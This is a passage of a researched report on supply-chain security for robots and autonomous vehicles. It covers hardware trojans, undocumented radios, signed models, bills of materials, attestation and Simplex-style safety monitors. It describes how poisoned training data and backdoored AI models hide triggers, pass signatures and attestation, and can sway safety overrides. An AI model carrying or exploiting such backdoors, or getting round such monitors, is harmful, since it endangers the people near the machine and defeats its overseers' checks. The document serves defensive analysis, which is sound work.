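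BYD objected that a "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring (Carscoops, *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed*, 2026). It also confirmed that it would send out a fix for the flaw in the entertainment system (Zurvas, *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*, 2026), so the flaw was real. The demonstration is not evidence that BYD or anyone else had planted a backdoor, because Fortify Labs assumed the maker's access from the start.

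### Unexplained radios in inverters and batteries

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Electricity companies usually put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, and a hidden radio could bypass it. The story, which TechCentral carried in full, relies on two unnamed people. One of them said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios.

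The two people did not name a manufacturer or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not find out how many products they had examined. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the radios suggest a common practice or a few assembly mistakes. Unnamed manufacturers also can't answer the accusation. The US energy department told Reuters that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent", and the Chinese embassy called the story a smear. A supplier might, for example, use the same circuit board in several products and leave the radio on all of them.

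US transport agencies have since repeated the warning. In August 2025 the Federal Highway Administration advised operators to check the inverters and batteries that power road signs, traffic cameras and weather stations, according to Reuters' *US Suspects China of Planting Radio Devices in US Highways*. The advisory drew on federal and state-level reporting, Dunya News adds, and again did not identify the products. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) cites the original Reuters story and a 2024 energy department report.

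The agencies clearly take the reports seriously, but a notice that cites the Reuters story doesn't independently confirm it. The US communications regulator went further and blocked new foreign-made inverters and advanced robots (Miller, 2026, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*). It narrowed the inverter rules a month later (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*).

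A model number and a photograph would let other people open the same product and look for the extra radio. Robots have battery electronics too, and a robot maker could check them the same way with little effort, since an extra radio is far easier to see than an altered transistor.

### The disputed chip and the server boards

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. They had examined the chip itself and found a hidden way to read and change protected information on it. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass a customer's security. Others concluded that the access was a flaw and not sabotage.

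The hidden access was real, but its purpose is disputed. As with an undocumented login on a robot, a leftover factory test feature could look just like a deliberate backdoor. Nobody showed that an outsider had added a circuit during manufacture, so the case does not confirm a hardware trojan.

The evidence is much weaker for the best-known accusation about planted hardware. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny components on server motherboards made in China and reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro, which supplied the motherboards, strongly denied it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials.

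Eight years later, nobody has publicly shown one of the altered boards. This counts heavily against the story, because the alleged implant was a separate part that someone could photograph, and many companies own boards they could compare.

Tampering in the supply chain does happen, however. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 onwards showed that US National Security Agency staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers and installed hidden firmware before delivery. The agency's tools also included USB cables containing radio transceivers. The public learned of the interceptions through the leak, rather than from a customer who had inspected a router. Hsiao and colleagues imagined the same supply-chain route for their drone implant, with a flight controller in place of network equipment.

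### What the missing cases imply

Finding no trojans is little evidence that none exist if nobody has looked in a way that would reveal one. Suppose someone considers two possibilities equally likely: half of all robot designs contain a hidden trojan, or one in a thousand does. Researchers then closely inspect 20 designs and find no tampering.

If half of all designs contain a trojan and each inspection has a 50% chance of catching one that is present, the chance of 20 clean results is (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)^20, or about 0.3%. If only one design in 1,000 contains a trojan, the chance is 99%. For someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely, 20 clean results would lower the probability that half of all designs are affected from 50% to 0.3%. If each inspection had only a 1% chance of catching a trojan, the same results would lower it only to 48%.

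Two people found the remote-access tunnel in Unitree's Go1 while working on their own robot dogs, and several other researchers have found serious flaws in Unitree's software. If most robots had an equally obvious remote-access service, people inspecting their network services would probably have found more of them by now.

For chips and models, the second case is more realistic, because outsiders can rarely run the tests that might reveal a trojan or a model backdoor. Even Mayoral-Vilches' study of the G1 would have missed a trojan inside the processor. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore very weak evidence of how many dormant trojans or poisoned models exist.

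If attackers were regularly triggering hidden behaviours in robots and vehicles, at least one well-documented case would probably have emerged by now. If a payload made cars leave the road or robots drop their loads, an investigator might notice what the accidents had in common after enough of them. An operation involving several companies also gives many people the chance to reveal it. But a payload that only leaks data could go unnoticed for much longer.

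Known trojans may be scarce because they are hard to find, but an equally plausible explanation is that attackers have easier options, such as the Bluetooth flaw. That explanation would no longer apply if manufacturers fixed the easy flaws.

The published cases are a poor guide to which manufacturers are worst. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive robot that no independent researcher has opened will have fewer published problems, regardless of how many it actually has.

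## What can records, signatures and attestation prove?

Records and signatures can show where a part or file came from and whether anyone has changed it since a known moment, but not whether it was harmless at that moment. They are therefore good at exposing a swapped component, an altered update or a forgotten remote-access program, but poor at exposing a trojan or poisoned model that was already there when the maker gave its approval.

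Most of these practices use a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. If someone changes one character of the file, the hash changes completely, and if the hash is well designed, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce a new one.

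### Vetting the supplier

A careful robot maker investigates its suppliers before buying from them. The standard US guide is NIST's SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). It explains how to write a supply-chain strategy, policies and plans, and how to assess the risk of each product and service. NIST last updated the text in November 2024 and added a fillable questionnaire for planning supplier assessments in December 2025.

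Vetting can establish that a foundry has rules about who may change a chip's layout, but not what is in any particular chip. A rogue engineer could break the rules even at a well-run foundry. The process also depends on the supplier answering the vetting questions and putting them to its own suppliers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, goes much further, calling for lists of approved manufacturers, rules that also bind subcontractors, and physical inspection of components. Small customers such as robot makers can't insist on much of this. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that buyers often lack the contractual leverage or technical visibility to check their suppliers, so they trust suppliers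 they should be checking.

### Lists of parts, programs and models

A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, lets a company find out quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a component of more than 10 million software projects, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026). Many developers had included the component without knowing, because it came inside something else they used. A company with complete lists could search them for the component's name.

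**Hardware.** The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a voluntary format for listing a product's parts in *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). The list can give each part's name, version, maker and place of manufacture. An inspector could check a battery board against the list and spot an undeclared radio of the kind US experts reportedly found. An altered chip would pass this check because it has the same name, maker and part number as a clean one. The list also describes the product as sold, so it may be out of date after a repair. The framework can record who supplied a part's firmware but provides no method for examining where that firmware came from.

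**Software.** CISA and 17 partner organisations updated the requirements for lists of software components in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component and a signature by the list's author. The list should cover every component, including hidden dependencies, and the author should mark any missing information as unknown or withheld.

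A complete list of this kind would have told owners of Unitree's Go1 robot dog about its CloudSail remote-access program. It would also have told owners of the G1 humanoid that their robot ran unsupported middleware, without anyone having to break in. But Unitree would have written both lists. According to CISA, a signature shows that nobody has altered a list since its author signed it, but accuracy and completeness need separate checks. One check is to scan the finished program for components missing from the list, which an owner can't do if the maker has encrypted the firmware.

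The CISA document adds no fields for AI and lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A model's weights are numbers, not code, so a maker could plausibly publish a valid software list that omits the model that controls the robot.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tried to fill this gap in May with a list for AI systems. Its recommended entries include a hash of the model, the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, a hash of each dataset, where the data came from, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and a link to the hardware list. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, a robot maker with these records can work out which of its products inherited it.

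The records won't reveal the backdoor. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned arm learned from 320 clean demonstrations and three bad ones. An accurate list for that arm would give the correct base model, dataset of 323 demonstrations and hashes. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that a list isn't sufficient on its own and should feed into tools that look for known vulnerabilities, but those tools can't find a backdoor that nobody has reported.

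### Where the training data came from

A provenance record documents a dataset's source and every later step in its handling. For robot demonstrations, it could list who steered the arm, on which machine, and who edited the recording. Zhang and colleagues note that in July 2024 NIST added guidance on dataset integrity and provenance checks to its secure-development practices, in SP 800-218A.

These records are most useful after someone has found a problem. Suppose a developer has 500 demonstrations, 20 from each of 25 people, and learns that one person poisoned five of theirs. If good records show who contributed each demonstration, the developer can discard that person's 20 and retrain on the other 480 instead of treating all 500 as suspect.

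If a car signs data as soon as it records them, provenance can also directly expose some attacks, such as a labelling firm rewriting the recorded steering. Provenance wouldn't help if the firm moved a lane line in the labels, because the firm created those labels and there is no earlier version to compare them with. It also wouldn't help against altered billboards beside the road, because the car would record and sign what the attacker had put there.

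Contributors, labelling firms and anyone else who handles the data have to keep these records. The developer must still judge whether the recordings are safe to train on. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating outside data until it passes automated screening and human review, but they describe reliable detection of malicious content as an open research problem.

### Signed datasets and models

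A signature on a dataset or model proves that the file is the one the key holder signed. This stops an outsider from replacing a good model with a bad one in a repository or during a download. A hash can also prevent this if the user gets the expected hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 that such a check could have blocked. Someone uploaded a malicious package to a public repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The installation tool downloaded the public copy instead of the real one, and the malicious package stole usernames and files from developers' computers. A tool that compared the package's hash with the real component's would have rejected it.

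Smith and Ingram recommend checking a hash or signature on every pre-trained model and testing the model in isolation before using it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and a year later they were still finding more. These models contained ordinary malware that ran when someone opened the file. People could not check every model on the site by hand, because it had over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI's commentary.

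A valid signature is no protection if the publisher is the attacker or has been deceived. The INFUSE backdoor, for example, would carry its publisher's genuine signature. Compressing a model by rounding its weights also changes the file's hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers what runs on the robot. The developer has to sign the compressed version too, preferably after testing it.

Robots need the same protection for updates and add-ons. GCVE's *Universal-robots UR+* lists a vulnerability, numbered in 2020, in which Universal Robots' industrial arms installed add-on components without an integrity check. Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but outsiders could obtain the key material and use it to alter the updates. If updates are signed, the robot needs to store only the public key, so an attacker can't get the private signing key by taking the robot apart.

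### Reproducible builds

A build system turns the source code that programmers write into the program that a robot runs. An attacker who controls the build system can add code that isn't in the source. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers put malicious code into a company's software update and gained access to thousands of networks. If a company signs an update after someone has tampered with it, the signature is still valid.

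In a reproducible build, two parties separately build the same source code and compare hashes of the resulting programs. If the hashes match, the program almost certainly came from that source, unless both parties used the same tampered tools. The maker has to show the second party the code and tell them exactly which tools and settings it used. This would be very useful to an independent inspector of a closed robot, because it shows that the program the company distributes was built from the source the inspector read.

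A weaker alternative is build provenance, a verifiable record of who built a program, how and from what. Zhang and colleagues describe SLSA, a framework that Google introduced in 2021. It has four levels, from no provenance to a build system hardened against tampering. The customer doesn't need the source code but must trust the build system.

Neither method works well for models. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different weights, because many processors work in parallel and small rounding differences build up. Even a perfect rerun wouldn't help against data poisoning, because training on the same recordings would reproduce the backdoor.

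### Verified start-up

Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) gives an unusually full account of how a commercial robot checks its own software. When someone switches on Spot, a robot dog, its computer first runs firmware from Intel and the motherboard's maker. That firmware checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to Spot's own software. If a check fails, the robot will not operate.

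Spot also has a TPM, a security chip that guards the key to its encrypted disk. The chip releases the key only if measurements of the firmware and start-up settings match those taken when it first secured the key. If someone moves the disk to another robot or tampers with the firmware, the disk stays locked. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches took apart had no separate TPM.

The whole process depends on the code that runs first. Boston Dynamics treats the Intel and motherboard firmware as trusted, so security depends on those suppliers being trustworthy. The company designed Spot's physical protections mainly for attackers with brief access, and warns that someone with a stolen Spot and unlimited time might find new ways in.

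Verified start-up doesn't make a computer less opaque. Boston Dynamics holds all the signing keys for Spot, so putting their own software on its main computer is as hard for an owner as for a thief, though owners choose when to install updates. Owners of Stretch, the company's warehouse robot, can download its service logs, but Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) states that the logs are encrypted to the company, so presumably only its staff can read them.

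### A worked example of attestation

Spot's measurements determine whether it unlocks its own disk. In remote attestation, a robot sends such measurements to someone else, who can then check which software it started.

The security chip keeps a stored value, which begins at zero each time the computer starts. Before a new component runs, the previous one calculates its hash and passes it to the chip, which applies this rule:

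new value = hash(old value joined with the component's hash)

No program can write to the stored value directly. Real values are typically 256 bits long, but this simplified example uses two digits. Here, "hash" means joining the two numbers into one four-digit number and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. For example, the operating system's hash is 17, so the second step joins 41 and 17 to make 4117, which leaves a remainder of 43.

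| Component | Its hash | Stored value, maker's software | Stored value, replaced operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader, which loads the operating system | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Operating system | 17 (replacement: 52) | 43 | 78 |
| Control software | 68 | 03 | 11 |
| Model | 25 | 34 | 58 |

The maker expects 34, so a report of 58 shows that something has changed. The replacement can't keep its own hash out of the result, because the bootloader sent that hash to the chip before running the replacement. It could send false hashes for later components to bring the result back to 34. Finding one that works is quick with only 97 possible values, but infeasible with 2^256.

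Now suppose that the operating system is genuine and the model is poisoned, with a hash of 90. The result depends on when the poison got in:

| What happened | Maker expects | Robot reports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone put the poisoned model on the robot after release | 34 | 02 |
| Someone poisoned the training data, and the maker approved and signed the resulting model | 02 | 02 |

The poisoned file is identical in both rows. Attestation detects it in the upper row because the maker had approved a different file. In the lower row, the maker calculated the expected value from the poisoned model, so the robot reports a matching value even though it misbehaves when it encounters the trigger.

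To request a report, an owner or inspector sends the robot a random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops malware from replaying an old, correct answer. The maker has to publish the expected value for every release and vouch for the chip's key. Even without the expected value, an owner whose robot answers such requests can check whether the stored value changed after a repair. If no update was installed, a change would need explaining.

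The measurement can miss problems that lie beneath it or arise after it. An attacker may exploit a flaw in a genuine program while it is running, without changing the start-up value. The check doesn't cover the microcontrollers at the joints unless the maker includes them. A trojan in the processor doesn't change any file, so a device with the HAMLOCK backdoor would report the correct model while its chip changed the answers. AI chips also vary in what they can verify independently. Thiergart and colleagues point out that code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the main processor, and that commercial designs don't account for physical attacks.

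### The practices against the three risks

| Practice | Hardware trojan | Poisoned data or model | Opaque primary computer | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier vetting | Finds weak controls, not altered chips | Finds careless data handling, not poison | Can establish the maker's policy on remote access | Suppliers and their subcontractors |
| Hardware bill of materials | Exposes an extra part, not a changed chip | No help | Shows which radios and modems are inside | Every parts supplier |
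| Software bill of materials | No help | Little help, and may omit the model | Exposes outdated or remote-access software, if the list is honest | The maker and its software suppliers |
| AI bill of materials | Only through its link to the hardware list | Traces models and data already known to be bad | Identifies the model, not its behaviour | Model and data suppliers |
| Dataset provenance | No help | Exposes later changes and traces bad contributors | No help | Contributors, labellers and editors |
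| Signed data and models | No help | Stops substitution after signing | Shows who issued a model, not what it does | Whoever publishes the file |
| Reproducible builds | No help | No help | Ties the program to source code that someone has inspected | A maker willing to share source code |
| Verified start-up | No help if the trojan is in the processor | Can block a swapped model, but accepts an approved one | Keeps out attackers' software, and often the owner's | The maker, and its chip and board suppliers |
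| Remote attestation | Same limit as verified start-up | Same limit as verified start-up | Shows which release started, not what it does | The maker, which must publish expected values |

These checks prove the least in the hardware column because they either describe a chip from outside or run on it. Only inspecting the chip can show that its circuits match the design.

### What makers publish and what companies know

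Boston Dynamics' documents explain how its checks work but don't include the records an outsider would need to repeat them. On its *Product Security* page, dated August 2026, Universal Robots invites reports of flaws in update signing and of any way to get unauthorised code onto a robot. The page includes no bill of materials, though a maker may give one to customers privately. Ubuntu's *Software bill of materials* page links to a public list of software components for each release of Ubuntu Core, an operating system for connected devices, so publication is feasible for at least part of a robot's software.

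Few companies seem to know their own AI supply chain well. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (March 2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University centre GCSCC, surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations. It found that 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and 28% had changed vendors over trust or compliance. These percentages match 14 and 5 of the 18 people, so the survey probably counted some organisations more than once. The sample is tiny, and the respondents were invited to a workshop on this subject, so they may be more aware of the gaps than most.

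The workshop's account of the obstacles is more informative than the percentages. Participants described suppliers that don't reveal their security practices, open-source data and models with no provenance tracking, and a lack of metrics for judging whether a service is secure. Some employees bypass security rules to save time, so a company's official list can omit models that its staff use. Plexal and GCSCC recommend AI bills of materials, monitoring and robustness tests to counter backdoored data and models. A bill of materials would help a company trace a bad dataset, but monitoring or tests would have to detect it.

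The survey covered organisations' sector, size and awareness of their supply chain, but not the cost of these practices. At 500 megabytes a second, a computer can hash a 14-gigabyte model in 28 seconds. Getting accurate information from dozens of suppliers, and updating it with every release, is likely to cost far more than the computing.

*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), an article by the US law firm Foley & Lardner, describes contracts as a way for manufacturers to secure evidence of a system's components, data and model history. Robot buyers could do the same. A useful contract would require a new software and AI list and the expected start-up value with every update, because an owner who can't read the primary computer can't reconstruct either after an accident.

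## Can a machine be made safe if one of its parts is compromised?

A robot maker can keep perfect records, sign every file and still ship a poisoned model. Some engineers therefore assume that at least one part is compromised and design the rest of the machine to limit what that part can do. This works well against obviously harmful actions, such as driving into a wall, provided the part that sets the limits is not itself compromised. It does little against harmful actions that look like normal work.

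*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the AI controller's authority, because nobody can yet fully verify a realistic controller. The restriction works the same way whether a backdoor or an ordinary error causes the AI's behaviour. A speed limiter, for example, only has to detect that the robot is going too fast, whereas a run-time detector like TrustVLA has to recognise signs of a trigger.

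### A simple controller that can overrule the AI

Most of these designs follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a backup can take over, and a monitor selects which of them controls the motors. The backup and the monitor should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the complex controller must be able to reach the motors only through the monitor.

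*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled rover whose computer was divided into two isolated virtual machines. One ran the neural network and had the camera and an internet connection. The other had no internet connection and sole control of the lidar and motors, so the network could not drive the motors directly. A monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and 1 metre per second closer in. At the closest range it stopped the rover, and a person had to approve the restart.

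The rover stopped short of a wall even when the network's output was fixed near the top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar readings. Nesti and colleagues then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished its 20-metre course, because the monitor slowed it whenever the walls were too close.

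The attack was mild, since it changed one multiplier and involved no attempt to break out of its virtual machine. Both virtual machines ran on the same chip, so a trojan like A2, which gives an ordinary program full control of the processor, might defeat the separation between them. A second chip would be safer, but it would add weight and use power.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a similar override on a simulated car. Their safety layer finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar readings, without machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least

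kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the software. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the layer would be certain to detect a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 68 km/h, ignoring reaction time, so the guarantee would hold only below that speed.

The team made the driving AI miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. They ran each test ten times:

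| Software | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 |
| AI with a full-stop override | 0 | 1 |
| AI with an override that uses lane data | 0 | 7 |

The full-stop override prevented every collision but also stopped the car for obstacles not in its way. The newer version gets the lane's position from the AI and only eases off the accelerator for an obstacle beside the lane.

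This makes the car more useful, but it gives a poisoned AI some influence over the override. Han and colleagues' backdoor moved lane lines. If a backdoor also hid an obstacle, the newer override might treat an obstacle in the lane as one beside it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover both errors at once. The cruder version would still brake, so it is safer against sabotage, but it finishes only one route in ten and few people would buy a car with it.

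The guarantee also assumes that the sensor data has not been falsified and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it would not cover the oncoming delivery rider whom *BadDreamer* made disappear.

### Limits on speed and force

For robots that work near people, Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that lists the force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. Speed limits are especially effective because a moving part's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter.

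Researchers have also begun to put safety filters over VLAs, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes. The filter changes each proposed movement as little as possible while keeping the robot inside a safe region. Suppose an arm must stay 20 cm from a person and is now 50 cm away, which leaves a margin of 30 cm. A typical rule is

next margin ≥ 0.9 × current margin

so each step can use up at most a tenth of the margin. If the VLA orders a move of 8 cm towards the person, the filter cuts it to 3 cm. The permitted step shrinks as the arm gets closer.

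These corrections can cause the VLA to make mistakes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a filter can push the robot into situations that the VLA's training demonstrations never covered. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, which adds to the data that must be protected from tampering.

A safety filter depends on accurate measurements. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports tests on a real drone with two flight controllers, each with its own satellite positioning, inertial sensor, magnetometer and barometer. When the researchers replaced a measurement with a constant or cut it to a quarter of its value, an ordinary filter let the drone enter a forbidden area. A filter designed to allow for false readings brought the drone back to safety.

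*SpecGuard* (Pattabiraman, 2024) reports a 92% recovery rate from sensor attacks on simulated and real vehicles. But the system's recovery controller is also a trained model, so the developer must protect a second model from poisoning.

### Sensors that can outvote a false one

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a wall and report 4.1, 4.0 and 9.0 metres. The average, 5.7 metres, is badly wrong, but the median, or middle value, is 4.1 because two of the three sensors are accurate. If the first and third sensors came from the same compromised supplier and both reported 9.0, the median would be 9.0, and the robot would keep driving towards a wall four metres away.

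If a machine's three sensors come from three independent suppliers, each with a 1% chance of being compromised, there is about a 0.03% chance that at least two sensors are compromised. If one supplier makes two of the three sensors, that chance rises to 1%, which is no better than relying on a single sensor.

In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee have each sensor report a range wide enough to cover its normal error. With three sensors, of which at most one is bad, the result runs from the lowest to the highest point that at least two ranges share. If each sensor above is accurate to 0.2 metres, the ranges are 3.9–4.3, 3.8–4.2 and 8.8–9.2, and the result is 3.9–4.2. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would report 4.4 instead of 9.0, which widens the result only to 3.9–4.3 but gives nobody a reason to suspect the sensor. If half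 or more of the sensors are bad, the result can be arbitrarily wide.

The order in which sensors report also matters, because an attacker who controls one sensor on a shared network can read the other sensors' earlier messages before choosing a false reading to send. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle, with one wheel sensor compromised. The estimated range for the vehicle's speed was 0.40 metres per second wide on average when the most precise sensors reported first, and 0.65 in the reverse order.

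In *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), Pajic, Weimer and colleagues set a LandShark vehicle to hold 1 metre per second and falsified the readings from its two wheel sensors and its GPS, one at a time, mostly to show 4 metres per second. The vehicle held its speed with the attack-resilient estimator, but not when the team switched to an ordinary one for about five seconds. The proven limit on the resilient estimator's error was 0.72 metres per second, though, which is large for a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second. A supplier who tampered with both wheel sensors would also have outvoted the GPS.

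More recent drone simulations show a similar breaking point. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), the position error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the reference points were false and 2.27 metres when half were.

Different kinds of sensors are less likely to share a weakness. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) argue in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that extra sensors of the same type don't help against an attacker who knows that type. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a lidar detect a vehicle that wasn't there, and a thermal camera exposed the false detection because that spot was no warmer than its surroundings.

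Sensors of different kinds often disagree even when none is compromised. *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a camera can miss a real obstacle in dim light, and a simple cross-check would then discard the lidar's correct detection. Braking whenever any sensor reports an obstacle is more cautious, but then an attacker who controls one sensor can stop the car at will.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies malware inside the lidar itself. The driving systems tested halted when the lidar data disappeared, but they passed along false shapes that looked plausible. The paper treats signed firmware and attestation inside the sensor as the primary defence, and comparison between sensors as a secondary one. That order makes sense for malware, but a second kind of sensor is still the better defence against the SenTrojan designs that change one component and contain no code.

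Accurate measurements can't make a machine safe if its motors are compromised. Pajic and colleagues call the lack of spare actuators their biggest limitation. The LandShark robot steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so it cannot steer properly if an attacker controls the motors on one side.

### Isolation and updates

The primary computer has to send commands to the motors, so it cannot be completely separated from them. An engineer can put a small controller between the computer and the motors to check each command, and give that controller its own connection to the brakes. The power supply must also be separated from the primary computer. According to Ruter, the mobile connection on Yutong's buses could reach the power supply.

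Designers can also separate network software from control software. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) does this for drones with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The evaluation, run in an emulator, measured message delays and memory use, so it provides more evidence about the overhead of isolation than about how well it stops an intruder.

Isolating a machine blocks software fixes as well as attacks. An owner who keeps a Unitree robot on a network with no internet connection, as Mayoral-Vilches advised, won't automatically receive a fix for the Bluetooth flaw. The owner could download each update on another computer, check its signature and install it by hand, but the robot stays vulnerable until someone does.

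Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release. A manufacturer might send a new version to 100 robots out of 10,000 and watch them for three days before updating the rest. If the update makes each robot fail visibly with a probability of 2% a day, the chance of seeing at least one failure in those 300 robot-days is 99.8%. If the update instead contains a backdoor whose trigger turns up once in 100,000 robot-days, the chance is 0.3%. Staging therefore catches clumsy sabotage and ordinary bugs but very few well-hidden backdoors. An owner with several robots can do the same by updating one first.

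Rollback requires the machine to keep an older version that still works. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* describes an extra board for drones that switches between two firmware versions if the main controller fails. The older version may contain flaws that the update fixed, so an attacker could benefit from forcing a rollback.

Tsai and colleagues tested automatic recovery on a QCar, a small-scale self-driving car. They altered its vision model or the model's settings while it drove. The car compared the files' hashes with trusted values, switched to a backup vision module and restored the originals. In one test, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoration took 0.002 seconds. In another, the car stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the tampering.

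Detection may often take longer than that. In the wider tests, hashes were updated every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so tampering just after a check could presumably go unnoticed for most of the interval. A full-size car at 50 km/h travels about 69 metres in five seconds.

### Harm within the limits

A safety controller that checks speed, force and distance has no information about the robot's intended task. Zhou and colleagues' poisoned robot competently picked up the wrong object, and Xu and colleagues' backdoor only opened a gripper. A robot could carry a pan of hot oil at a permitted speed and then let go without breaking any of these limits.

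Engineers can add rules about particular objects. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work by Brunke and colleagues that enforces safety constraints based on meaning as well as geometry. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and software has to recognise the objects. If that software is another trained model, it could be poisoned too.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over is usually safer, but it requires finding the hard shoulder and a gap in the traffic, which normally takes the same AI that the monitor has just overridden. Bansal and colleagues offer a partial solution. The safety layer sends the AI the obstacle's location, requests a new plan and checks it before allowing it. In a separate simulation, the car finished 29 of 39 routes this way. If the new plan fails the check, the car still has to brake.

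Walking humanoids are harder to make safe because they may fall if their motors stop. Nesti and colleagues' other test machine, a pendulum balanced upright, is a simple version of this problem. Its backup controller can't just switch off, because it has to keep the pendulum balanced. The monitor repeatedly checks whether the pendulum is still in a position from which the backup is certain to recover, and switches to the backup before the pendulum leaves that region. When someone pushed the pendulum, the backup steadied it and then handed control back to the neural network.

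A humanoid has 20 or more joints and its contact with the floor keeps changing, so finding the equivalent region is far harder. The backup would also need a tilt sensor and working leg motors. If it shared the AI's tilt sensor, a trojan in that sensor could give both of them false readings.

### Who checks the safety controller?

The safety controller also comes from a supply chain, so putting a monitor on a second chip adds little protection if both chips come from the same compromised supplier. Hsiao and colleagues propose a drone implant that targets the failsafe, and they conclude that designers must protect the processor with both hardware and software.

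A simple controller is at least easier to inspect than the computer it supervises. It can run on a small microcontroller from a different supplier, made with older technology. Older chips have larger features, which makes them easier to check by imaging, and Puschner and colleagues missed alterations only on the chip with the smallest features. A robot maker that can afford to have only one chip examined this way should choose the one that can stop the motors.

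## What do governments require, and does it address these risks?

Governments mostly regulate where a machine comes from or how its maker manages security. None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or China requires a robot maker to photograph the chip that can stop the motors, scan a model for backdoors or let an owner's inspector read the primary computer. The American rules depend most on origin and changed a great deal in 2026.

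### The American block on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. This bars new foreign-produced robots from the US market unless the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) tells the FCC that a device or class of devices poses no such risk.

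The FCC did not examine any robots itself. The law requires it to list whatever the security agencies identify, and a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it their finding the day before.

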